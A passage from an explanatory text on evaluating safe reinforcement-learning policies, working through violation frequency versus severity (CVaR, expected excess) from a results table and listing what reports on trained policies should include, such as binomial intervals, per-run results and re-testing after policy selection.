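| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

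The table has only one training run per setting, so it can't show how the number of hazards affects the tail. But it contains a measured example of the conflict between policies B and C. The run with two hazards had a higher share of safe episodes than the run with one (94% versus 90%), but also a higher CVaR (116.2 versus 40.9).

The published figures are enough to calculate the severity. With one hazard, the ten unsafe episodes were the worst tenth, so their average cost was 40.9, which is 15.9 over the budget. The expected excess is therefore 1.59 per episode. With two hazards, six episodes were unsafe, so the worst tenth also includes four safe ones with a cost of at most 25 each. The six unsafe episodes must therefore have had an average cost between 177 and 194, which puts the expected excess between 9.1 and 10.1 per episode.

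The two-hazard policy would meet an indicator budget of 8% but not an excess budget of 5, while the one-hazard policy would meet only the excess budget. The difference in frequency could easily be due to chance, since the 95% intervals for six and ten violations in a hundred are about 2% to 13% and 5% to 18%. The difference in severity is much larger. A designer who looked only at the share of safe episodes would pick the two-hazard policy, which has a reward of −0.4.

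### What to report

Readers can't tell how severe the violations were from "94% safe", or how many there were from a CVaR. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, treating failure probability, event rate and expected severity as separate targets. A rate also needs a unit, because violations per step, per episode and per hour can rank policies differently.

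A useful report on a trained policy would include:

- The reward, from the same episodes as the costs, because a policy can look safe by doing nothing.
- The mean cost and its limit.
- The number of violations, the threshold and an exact binomial interval. In the robot's hundred episodes, five cost more than 20 dollars, so the rate is 5% and the 95% interval is about 1.6% to 11.3%.
- The expected excess or the CVaR, with its threshold a or share q, an interval, and the largest single cost. One episode accounts for 80 of the robot's 117 dollars of excess over 20 dollars, which warns the reader not to trust the average too far.
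- The number of test episodes per policy and the number of training runs, with each run's result. Three runs with CVaRs of 5, 5 and 50 average 20, which hides the failure of one of them against a budget of 25.
- How the tester chose the episodes, and whether the policy acted as it will in use. Tetteh and Fleming switched off the randomness in each policy's actions, so their results may not apply to a robot that keeps it on.

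If the designer used a test to choose between policies, the chosen policy needs a new test. Suppose 20 policies each violate the threshold in 2% of episodes. If each is tested for 100 episodes, there is a 94% chance that at least one shows no violations, even though it is no safer than the others.

An evaluation should always report the quantity that training did not limit. A policy trained with an indicator penalty may violate the threshold rarely but with the most harmful outcomes, so the severity of its violations needs checking. A policy trained on expected excess may exceed the threshold slightly in almost every episode, so its violation rate needs checking. The evaluation should also report the quantity that training did limit. Keswani and colleagues adjust λ using the CVaR of recent episodes, but they report only mean cost in their main results table and use it to judge safety, so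 a reader can't tell whether the tail constraint held.
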